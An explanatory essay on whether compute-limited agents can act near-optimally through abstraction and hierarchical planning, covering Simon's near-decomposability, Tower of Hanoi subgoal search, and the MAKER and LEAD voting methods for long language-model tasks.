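# Abstraction and Hierarchical Planning: Can Compute-Limited Agents Act Almost Optimally in Complex Worlds?

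## Bounded agents in a complex world: Simon's argument and the reply

Hierarchical planning means deciding what to do in stages. A planner first chooses intermediate conditions to aim for and multi-step actions that reach them, then works out the detailed movements. The method relies on abstraction, a simplified description of a problem that drops detail so that planning takes less computation. For example, someone driving from Leeds to Bristol plans which motorways and junctions to use, but decides on lane changes while driving.

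Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such shortcuts since the 1950s, because exact planning is infeasible for nearly every problem of practical size. It is less clear how much performance an agent loses by using them. If the loss is very small, an agent with modest computing power can act almost optimally in a world far too complicated for it to model. This matters to AI safety because some arguments about dangerous systems depend on how effectively those systems pursue their goals.

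### Simon's scissors

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. Economists of the time described a decision maker who lists every possible action, attaches a probability and a payoff to each outcome, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Simon thought no real person could do this, and asked what people do instead.

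One answer was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. A house seller who accepts the first offer above £300,000 is satisficing. The standard can fall after a month without offers or rise after many early ones. A maximizer would hold out for the best offer anyone would ever make, and could never be sure of having seen it. A satisficer with a high standard may still get nearly the best price. Satisficing is therefore compatible with near-maximizing, which means achieving almost the best attainable result by a stated measure, regardless of the agent's internal process.

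Simon's "Invariants of Human Behavior" (1990) compares rational behavior to a pair of scissors whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". We can infer little about an actor's behavior from its computing power unless we also know the task. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, so there are about 30⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹¹⁸, possible sequences. No computer will ever check them all, but a computer can check every possible game of noughts and crosses in an instant.

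*Learning in a Small/Big World*, a 2020 economics paper, expresses much the same idea as a ratio. It defines a world as small when N/M is small, where N is the complexity of the problem and M is the cognitive ability of the person facing it. If M and N both rise tenfold, the ratio stays the same. This is the main reason to doubt that cheap computation will turn satisficers into maximizers.

Simon was not consistent about whether the limits of the mind or the environment mattered more. Enrico Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work, one about adaptation, one driven by the limits of the mind and one driven by the environment. The environment is more important for abstraction, because an agent can safely ignore details only in a world where they don't matter much.

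### The dispute, step by step

1. Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume strong maximizing. A system that pushes a slightly wrong goal to its extreme can do far more damage than one that stops at "good enough".
2. Real systems are bounded. MIRI (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes what an agent larger than its environment could do: hold an exact model of that environment and think through every possible course of action. An agent at work in the physical world is in no such position.
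3. Computation gets cheaper, so the limits of today's systems may be temporary.
4. Tasks and environments grow harder too. If difficulty keeps pace with computing power, the agent is no nearer to maximizing than it was before.
5. Abstraction may break the link between an environment's complexity and the cost of acting well in it. An agent that can safely ignore most of the world does not pay for the complexity of what it ignores.

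Hardly anyone disputes that real systems are bounded or that computation gets cheaper. The live disagreements are over whether difficulty really keeps pace, and over how often an agent can sidestep it by abstraction. (Whether cheap planning would then make a system behave like a maximizer is a further question.)

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who study reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), gave the complexity premise its modern form in 2024 and called it the big world hypothesis. As Jeen restates it in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It cannot perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state, so it must make sound decisions from a limited understanding.

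Javed had put forward the hypothesis in an earlier talk at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). According to Amii's summary in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such an agent cannot represent the optimal policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation), even with infinite data. But it can keep relearning. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes learning in a big world as tracking rather than memorization, and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the world looks ever-changing to so small an agent. Similarly, a hiker with room for only one page of map has to redraw it every few miles, even though the terrain itself doesn't change.

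Javed and Sutton give two reasons, both of which Jeen reports, why faster computers wouldn't let agents catch up with the world's complexity. First, more computing power also brings finer sensors, whose data is harder to simulate. Jeen points out that smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. Second, computing power makes the other agents in the world more complicated. Simulating a game of Go against a beginner only requires modeling the beginner's moves as close to random, while simulating a game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, requires modeling AlphaZero's whole policy.

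These are good reasons to think that nobody will simulate the world in full, but weaker reasons to think that acting well must always take a lot of compute. An agent with a sharper camera can discard the extra pixels if its task doesn't depend on them. Predicting AlphaZero's moves takes a model of AlphaZero, but a perfect Go strategy, if anyone had one, would guarantee at least the result of perfect play against every opponent without a model of any of them. Stronger rivals do make simplifying riskier, because AlphaZero might find a flaw in a simplified strategy that a beginner probably never would.

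Javed and Sutton themselves describe the opposing view, that many problems have simple solutions. Jeen instead contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), who observed that the internal representations of vision and language models grow more alike as the models get larger. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, large networks may come to model the world fairly accurately. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern similarly expected networks to become "more Bayesian as problems get harder", meaning closer to ideal reasoning under uncertainty. The view that solutions are simple is more modest than either, because a good policy for a particular task could be simple even if the world is impossible to model.

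A capable agent that handles many kinds of tasks can leave only so much out of its model of the world. An assistant that takes on any errand has to account for the weather, which a chess program can ignore. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof about agents that can reach a wide variety of distant goals. Someone who sets such an agent one goal after another and records its actions can work out an approximate model of its environment from those actions alone. The bound on the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require, so quadrupling n halves the bound. The original proof covered a finite, fully observable world and an agent that never acts at random. The extension also covers agents less general than the first proof required, as well as agents that sometimes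 act at random, though the model recovered from agents that act at random is worse.

### An agent inside its own world

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the agent and the environment as separate systems, so an engineer can in principle make the agent larger than the environment. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* by building the agent out of parts of its world.

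Their environment can run any algorithm, and every small part of it changes by the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next color depends only on the cell and its eight neighbors. The agent is a finite patch of such a world. Some cells receive its inputs, some carry its outputs, and the rest serve as its memory. Its capacity cannot exceed the size of that memory, so however large the patch is, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

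Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that an agent of this kind does worse if it ever stops learning. The proof is for a particular objective, which they call interactivity and define as

K(future) − K(future | past).

K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behavior, measured first with no input and then with the agent's past behavior as input. Interactivity is high when future behavior is complicated but predictable from past behavior. Nobody can compute K in general, so the theorem's version of interactivity uses the agent's own prediction errors instead.

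The proof does not cover an agent with a more ordinary objective, such as keeping a house warm. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behavior with an equal or lower level, including reward-seeking behavior. Whether or not they are right, an agent does not have to be larger than the world to be optimal at something in it. For example, a child who has mastered noughts and crosses plays the game perfectly despite being a tiny part of the universe.

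### Near-decomposability

Simon had supplied much of the reply almost thirty years before the essay on scissors. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems usually take the form of hierarchies, in which each system consists of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. He also argued that these hierarchies are often nearly decomposable, meaning that each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods.

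Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, with a thermometer in each cubicle. If the temperatures vary widely at first, the cubicles within each room will be at roughly the same temperature a few hours later, though the rooms may still differ widely. A few days later, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building will change from then on. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, so three temperatures are then enough instead of eight.

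Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. This rate is large for neighbors in the same room, at most some small number ε for neighbors separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. A smaller ε makes the three-number description more accurate, but fewer systems then qualify. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, but held that they are common in nature. Atoms bind more tightly within molecules than between them, and office workers deal mostly with their own department. Simon called the general idea that most things are only weakly connected to most other things the "empty world hypothesis."

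Even in the building, though, the short description fails for some purposes. Predicting which cubicle will be unbearable for the next ten minutes requires readings from the cubicle thermometers, and a seating plan based on room averages may put somebody in the hottest cubicle. The economy, another of Simon's examples, decomposes fairly well by industry, except that consumption is strongly linked to nearly everything.

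### The safe with ten dials

The same 1962 paper gives an example of how large the savings can be. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a blind search has to try half of them on average, about 5 × 10¹⁹. A machine testing a billion combinations a second would need nearly 1,600 years. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so the safe opens after about 500.

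Adding an eleventh dial multiplies the blind search by 100 but adds only 50 trials to the search by ear. A blind searcher whose computer becomes a hundred times faster can therefore search exactly one more dial in the same time. For the burglar who hears clicks, the number of trials needed to act well grows much more slowly than the number of possible worlds, which is what the reply to Simon's scissors depends on.

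All of this depends on some generous assumptions. Each dial's correct setting must be independent of the others, so that the burglar never has to change a dial once it is right. The click must be reliable and immediate, and the burglar must know what it means. Setting all ten dials correctly must also be enough to open the safe, with no further condition that the clicks don't reveal.

The saving shrinks when the dials are not independent. Suppose two of the ten dials click only when both are right. That pair has 10,000 combinations and takes about 5,000 trials, so the total rises from 500 to about 5,400. If the dials form five such pairs, the total is about 25,000, which is still trivial for a machine. If the lock clicks only when all ten are right, the burglar learns nothing before the safe opens and is back to 5 × 10¹⁹ trials. So abstraction can still work with a fair amount of dependence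 between parts, provided it stays within small groups.

Simon warned in a footnote that the safe example may exaggerate the savings, since it assumes that all arrangements are equally likely. Real searchers seldom start out knowing so little. His parable of two watchmakers understates the savings. Tempus builds watches of 1,000 parts in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work at each call. Assuming a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption per part, Simon roughly calculated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

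### How often does the world click?

The burglar's advantage comes from the safe's feedback. Simon stated explicitly that selective search always depends on some kind of feedback from the environment, so the empirical question is how many real problems provide it.

Experiments on chess memory suggest that human expertise depends heavily on familiar structure. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) recounts work by Adriaan de Groot and others in which players saw a position for about five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters could replace 20 to 24 pieces from a real game almost without error, while weak players could replace hardly any. When the experimenters placed the same number of pieces at random, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. Simon explains this by proposing that masters store a position as a handful of familiar relations, such as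 a castled king behind its pawns. These relations are a very efficient abstraction of the positions that occur in play, but they are of little use for the far larger number of other possible positions.

Simon also recognized a selection effect, in that important complex systems that are not hierarchic might largely escape human observation and understanding. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic or see hierarchy because that is the part they can understand. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of the paper, thought near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so a weak link may have large effects that nobody can predict in general. He preferred to call complex systems decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram reaches a similar position from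 computation in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. He argues that abstraction works where the world contains "pockets of reducibility", regions in which a shortcut exists, but that even the network of pockets can be irreducible.

Cilliers's objection seems right for some systems but not others, and we can't tell which from ε alone. In the building, heat flows in proportion to temperature differences, so a small leak between rooms stays small. In a system that amplifies small differences, the same ε could determine the outcome.

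### Terms and yardsticks

The building and safe examples illustrate most of the terms researchers use for abstraction in planning. State abstraction means treating several distinct situations as one. For example, using a single thermometer per room groups together all arrangements of cubicle temperatures that have the same room average. A good state abstraction can depend on what the agent is trying to do. In a doctoral thesis on planning agents, Zhao (2025) had the agent attend to the aspects of the state most relevant to its current intentions, and called this "spatial abstraction".

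Splitting the safe into ten one-dial problems is decomposition, because the solver handles each part separately. "First dial correct" is a subgoal, an intermediate condition the burglar aims for on the way to opening the safe. "Turn the first dial until it clicks" is an option, a multi-step action with a rule for when it may start, a way of behaving and a rule for when it ends. Options shorten plans. Forty small steps with three choices each make 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹⁹, while four options in a row, each picked from a menu of ten, make 10,000. The agent still has to carry out each option, and somebody has to come up with the menu. In most real problems, nobody marks the useful subgoals as the clicks do on the safe, which is why Sutton has proposed an architecture called OaK whose agents create their own.

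A leak is a failure caused by a detail that the abstraction left out but the outcome depended on. For example, if the locksmith adds a false click to the third dial, the burglar who stops at the first click on every dial finishes in a few hundred trials, but the door does not open.

How serious a leak is depends on how it is measured. One measure is value loss, the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the optimal policy. If the best policy for a delivery robot would earn 100 points a day and the robot earns 97, its value loss is 3. Computing value loss exactly requires knowing the optimum, which researchers usually know only for small problems.

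In games between opponents, a better measure is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. At a stake of one dollar a round, the strategy's exploitability is therefore 25 cents a round, even if no opponent ever notices the pattern.

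For messy work such as writing software, nobody knows the optimum and there is no single opponent, so evaluators use the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes to a set standard. It is the least informative of these measures. A program that passes every test counts as a full success even if a better one would run ten times faster.

Beating humans does not show that an agent with limited computing power can get close to the best result its environment allows. IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine some 300 million moves a second, defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later chess programs are far stronger, so both Deep Blue and Kasparov were a long way from perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a perfect program can only draw against a careful adult, so failing to beat humans does not show that a program is far from optimal. Where players hide information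 from each other, a strategy can beat every human who plays against it and still be highly exploitable, because people are often bad at finding the best reply. A system that is far from optimal might still outmaneuver people, which could be enough to make it dangerous.

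## Tower of Hanoi: subgoals in search and in execution

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The stack starts on the first peg with the largest disk at the bottom, and the player has to move it to the third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time, from the top of one peg to the top of another, and may not place a disk on a smaller one. Mathematicians know the shortest solution for any number of disks, so we can work out exactly how far a simplified way of planning falls short of optimal.

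The solution is recursive. To move 20 disks to the third peg, first move the top 19 to the second peg, then move the largest disk to the third, then move the 19 on top of it. Moving 19 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same recipe applies again, down to a single disk. If M(D) is the number of moves for D disks, then

M(D) = 2M(D − 1) + 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ᴰ − 1. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves.

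These subgoals don't add any moves. The largest disk can't move until the other 19 are together on a single peg, so every solution has to gather them there first. An agent that plans through the subgoals therefore finds the shortest solution, and its value loss is zero.

The agent still has three kinds of work to do: finding the plan, describing it and carrying it out. The description is very short. For an even number of disks, two rules are enough. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The same two rules work for 20 disks and for the 64 in the puzzle's legend, which would take the monks about 585 billion years at one move a second.

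Other long plans can be much harder to write down. Bäckström and Jonsson point out that most formal planning languages allow problems whose shortest plan is exponentially long. Some of these plans have a compact description, often through macros that call themselves as the Hanoi recipe does, but they proved that not all of them do. If a plan of a million moves has no pattern, the agent has to store every move or work it out again.

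### Searching with subgoals

A planner that doesn't know the recipe has to search for a solution. If it has b choices at each step and the solution takes n steps, there are bⁿ sequences to try. Nearly every Hanoi position offers three legal moves, two for the smallest disk and one for some other disk, so b is about 3. A problem that needs 12 moves then has about 3¹² = 531,441 sequences.

Suppose that three subgoals divide the route into four stretches of three moves. Each stretch has 3³ = 27 sequences, and the planner can finish one stretch before it starts the next, so it tries at most 4 × 27 = 108 sequences. If the solution were twice as long, the planner would try at most 216 sequences over eight stretches, while the blind search would have about 282 billion to try.

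Richard Korf published this analysis in 1987. Bergmann and Wilke note in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* that the saving is greatest when the stretches are about equally long. If the three subgoals come right after the first, second and third moves, the final stretch is nine moves long, and the planner has to search 3 + 3 + 3 + 19,683 = 19,692 sequences. The stretches must also be independent, as the rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building almost are. If the planner has to undo the first stretch to complete the second, it has to search over both together.

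With several levels of subgoals, the search can shrink from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) gave a set of assumptions sufficient for this reduction and tested the method on problems that met them and on others that didn't. Hanoi still takes a lot of search, because the length of the solution roughly doubles with each added disk.

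The comparison with bⁿ also somewhat overstates the benefit of subgoals. Many of the 531,441 sequences lead to the same positions, and a planner that remembers the positions it has visited doesn't need to search from them again. Four disks have only 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements, and 20 disks have about 3.5 billion, which a modern computer could search in full. *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) reported an early experiment in which the benefit of abstraction depended largely on how much of the space the original search explored. Abstraction exponentially reduced the work of breadth-first search, which covers the whole space. The reduction was smaller for depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it gets stuck and then backs up.

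*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that builds the hierarchy itself from the problem definition, so nobody has to supply the subgoals. ALPINE works out which facts can affect which others, then sorts the facts into levels so that the planner never has to disturb those on a higher level while it deals with a lower one. In Hanoi, only smaller disks can block a disk, so the largest disk can go at the top of the hierarchy, with one further disk at each level below. The plan for the largest disk alone is a single move. Adding the other disks one at a time lengthens the plan to three moves, then seven, then fifteen, and the planner never has to insert more than one move of the new disk before each existing move and one after the last.

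On four kinds of problem, including Hanoi and machine-shop scheduling, ALPINE took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds of computing time to build a hierarchy. The same planner searched far less and found shorter solutions with these hierarchies than without them. ALPINE builds a new hierarchy for each problem because a detail in one problem may be essential in another. If a robot has to carry boxes between rooms, the planner can ignore the doors at first, since the robot can open them on the way, but if the task is to close a particular door, the planner has to consider that door from the start.

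When the gaps are independent, several planners can fill them in at the same time. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) showed that this can reduce the search further, from linear to logarithmic, though the monks would still have to make their moves one at a time.

### Abstract plans that don't work out

ALPINE's hierarchies do not guarantee that the planner can turn a given abstract plan into a detailed one. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the stronger guarantee. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever the original problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract solution without going back to change it. Hanoi has the property because small disks can always move over large ones, so the planner can clear them out of the way whatever the plan for the large disks. But Helmert (2006),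 in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, observes that planners can rarely count on this property in practice.

To see what happens without it, suppose an abstract plan has ten steps and the planner can fill in each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The whole plan then works with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the planner has to try about three abstract plans on average to find one that works. If each step takes three moves, this is still far less work than a blind search over the same 30 moves, which have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences.

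But failures are often not independent. Suppose a locked door blocks the only corridor and the planner's model leaves out doors. Every plan that uses the corridor fails for the same reason, and the planner may try thousands of these plans before trying something else.

Bacchus and Yang had seen hierarchies slow planners down in their own experiments, and wrote *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* to explain why. They treat the search as a tree in which each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and each plan has some probability p of being workable. When p is 1, there are no dead ends. When p is below 1/B, most plans are dead ends, but these fail early and waste little work. The worst cases lie in between, where a bad plan can survive several levels of refinement before it fails. For example, if B is 10 and p is 0.5, dead ends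 multiply the work roughly fivefold for each extra level. Bacchus and Yang found that B is usually large in practice, so planners with unreliable hierarchies nearly always fall into this bad range.

For a given set of probabilities, Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies usually do better when the steps likely to fail come early, at the abstract levels, because the planner then detects a bad plan before working out most of the details.

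Bergmann and Wilke give an example of an abstract plan that doesn't help at all. It is easiest to picture with three switches, all off at first, where the goal is to have only the third on. Switch 1 can be flipped only when exactly one of the other two is on, switch 2 only when the other two are in the same position, and switch 3 only when at least one of the others is on. The shortest solution is to flip 2, 1, 3, 2, then 1. A planner that leaves switch 1 out of its description also loses the conditions on the other two, since both involve switch 1. It finds a one-step plan to flip switch 3, which is impossible at the start. If it turns on switch 2 to make that step possible and then flips switch 3, its only next move is to turn switch 3 off again.

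In 1995 Bäckström and Jonsson constructed problems in which planning with a hierarchy is exponentially slower than planning without one. A variation on Hanoi shows one way this can happen. A robot has to get through a locked door. It can either solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi built into the lock or fetch a key from the next room. If the planner's abstract model leaves out the disks, solving the lock counts as one step and fetching the key as three (walk over, pick it up, walk back). So the planner chooses the lock and then has to work out more than a million moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but solving the lock still counts as one step in the abstract plan.

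The downward refinement property doesn't prevent this, because the robot can open the lock. The property guarantees that a detailed plan exists but doesn't limit its length. Helmert makes the related point that, with a badly chosen abstraction, meeting the conditions for the first abstract step can be harder than solving the original problem directly. An obvious remedy is to attach an estimated length to each abstract step, but the planner then needs a way to obtain those estimates.

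Planners can also summarize details instead of dropping them. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) calls an abstraction sound only if every plan that works in the abstract model has a detailed version that also works. In its example, a delivery company can't use one road in bad weather or for express shipments. The abstract model leaves out both conditions, but it labels a shipment "priority" if either one applies. It then rules out plans that would fail by not allowing priority shipments on the route that uses that road.

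### Reasoning models and long solutions

Hanoi attracted attention again in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave several puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. For Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. They did well with a few disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) puts the drop after five or six disks, while *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around eight, where the solution has 255 moves. The models also wrote less on the hardest versions than on moderately hard ones.

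Telling the models how to solve the puzzle made little difference, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the plan rather than finding it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a reply co-written by Alex Lawsen that supports this reading, having found that the same models could write a short program that prints the complete solution. Lawsen and other critics also argued that a model might fail simply because the list of moves was too long for its output limit.

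To test that explanation, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. So the output limit cannot be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

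The length of the solution isn't the whole explanation either. In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Some of Apple's versions have no solution, because a three-seat boat is too small for more than five pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept to solvable versions, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but had much more trouble with five pairs and three seats. The five-pair problem has very few solutions, far fewer than the 100-pair one.

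Anyone who needed to solve Hanoi would use the program, so the failure to write out the moves has little practical importance in itself. It matters for long tasks that nobody can hand over to a program because each step needs judgment. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and we can infer little about current ones from the number of disks at which they failed. But repeated steps compound the risk of error for any model. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it has a 77% chance of finishing eight disks, a 36% chance of finishing ten and practically no chance of finishing 20. For an even chance at 20 disks, it could make at most about one error in 1.5 million moves.

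### MAKER: a million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the Cognizant AI Lab, solved the 20-disk puzzle in November 2025 with a system called MAKER. They could use gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning, because they arranged the work so that errors would rarely go uncorrected.

Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the two rules for even numbers of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model returns its next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The rest of the history is left out toprevent errors, since language models become less reliable as their context fills up. Under these rules the model doesn't have to plan, because it only has to identify which disk moved last and which disks are on top, then write out the new position correctly.

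The system then repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each response is right with probability p and, as a worst case, that all the wrong responses agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For every sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence that the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, so the sequence that the right answer wins is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. With p = 0.99, the odds in favor of the right answer are 99 to 1 when the required lead is one vote and 99² to 1 when it is two.

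| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Going from three to four votes raises the number of calls by only about a third, from 3.2 million to 4.3 million, but turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. In general, the lead in votes the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

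Voting works this well only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce 500 moves, a model with p = 0.99 would get a whole batch right less than 1% of the time, and the system would need to generate more than a hundred batches, on average, to get one correct vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Similarly, the burglar saves so much time on the safe with ten dials only because each dial gives its own click.

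In its final setup, MAKER also discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or had the wrong format, and asked the model again. About 0.1% of normal-length responses were wrong, compared with about 10% of those over about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model misread the position, couldn't reconcile it with the rules, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the output limit. Discarding badly formatted answers worked better than trying to repair them, because they tended to contain reasoning errors too.

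With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three responses per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Calling a more expensive model once per move would have cost more than this, even if that model never made a mistake.

Move 10,241 showed how the method could have failed. It took 18 rounds of voting, while most moves were decided almost immediately. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. In several responses, the model read the stack upside down, treated disk 14 as the top disk and placed disk 13 on it. The formula assumes that a vote is equally likely to be wrong at every move, but here the model was far more likely than usual to repeat the same mistake. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes afterward.

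Before MAKER began, people had supplied the strategy, decided that one step meant one move, and chosen a notation that contains everything the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their experiment as a test of execution alone. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they had the model itself divide up the problem and vote on the divisions as well as the answers. With enough votes, this version scored 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. That is some evidence that models can divide up problems themselves, though people have known how to divide up multiplication for centuries.

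### Checkers Jumping: a few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same approach on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping and found that it failed after fewer than 200 moves. The board is a row with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them, and the two colors have to swap places. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other color, but it can't move back. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt included a strategy for solving the puzzle.

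On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of o4-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model) never exceeded 8% at any step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few of them once n reached 12. If p, the chance that a single vote is right, is 0.4 and the wrong answers agree, then under the formula the right answer has only a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three, and a 2% chance when it is ten. More votes make the result worse in this case because most of them are wrong. The next call then starts from the wrong position and has no record of the correct one.

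Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition). It first prompts the model for the next move n times and accepts the answer if all n agree. Otherwise, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the current move it proposes, and LEAD collects more sequences until one move is three votes ahead.

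The table gives o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs.

| n | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD did better at n = 13 than at n = 12, although the n = 13 solution is longer. The same pattern appeared when Pushkin and Abbé also included sequences from one position further back, so it probably isn't due to chance. Success seems to depend more on which hard steps come up than on the total number of moves.

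Looking ahead works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, got its hardest step right only half the time when it started from the position just before that step. It was right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. The model could therefore make the move, but the decomposition left out helpful information by showing it only the current position. When Pushkin and Abbé let o4-mini look ahead only from the current position, its success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero.

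The extra reliability takes many more tokens. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, or about 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per attempt with ordinary voting.

Methods that use less compute may work for this particular puzzle. At o4-mini's two hardest steps for n = 13, the main error was leaving out one checker when copying a long run of red ones, which made the board too short. In the Hanoi experiment, MAKER rejected any position that didn't contain all 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would catch these errors, but Pushkin and Abbé compared LEAD with voting alone, without MAKER's checks. They suggest numbering the checkers individually, like the disks in Hanoi, but did not test this. They also found that the difficult steps are largely different for different models, so a vote among several models might correct some errors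 that one model repeats.

LEAD looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. At n = 17, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer every time, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers from 17 to 70 to get enough disagreement. With that change, 80% of runs succeeded. LEAD still accepts a mistake that the model makes in all 70 answers.

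## Grid worlds: what options and merged states cost in value

In the Tower of Hanoi, planning through subgoals adds no moves, because every solution has to pass through them. Most problems are more complicated. A robot crossing a building, for example, may have several possible routes, its wheels may slip, and arriving late may be worth less than arriving early. To measure how much value is lost through abstraction under these conditions, researchers often use small grids, where a computer can calculate the optimal policy exactly and compare it with the policy produced by a simplified plan.

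### Four rooms

The classic example is a grid from Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). It has four rooms in a square, with a one-cell hallway between each pair of neighboring rooms. A robot can move up, down, left or right. Each move works with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot goes in one of the other three directions at random. If it would hit a wall, it stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell and nothing for any other move.

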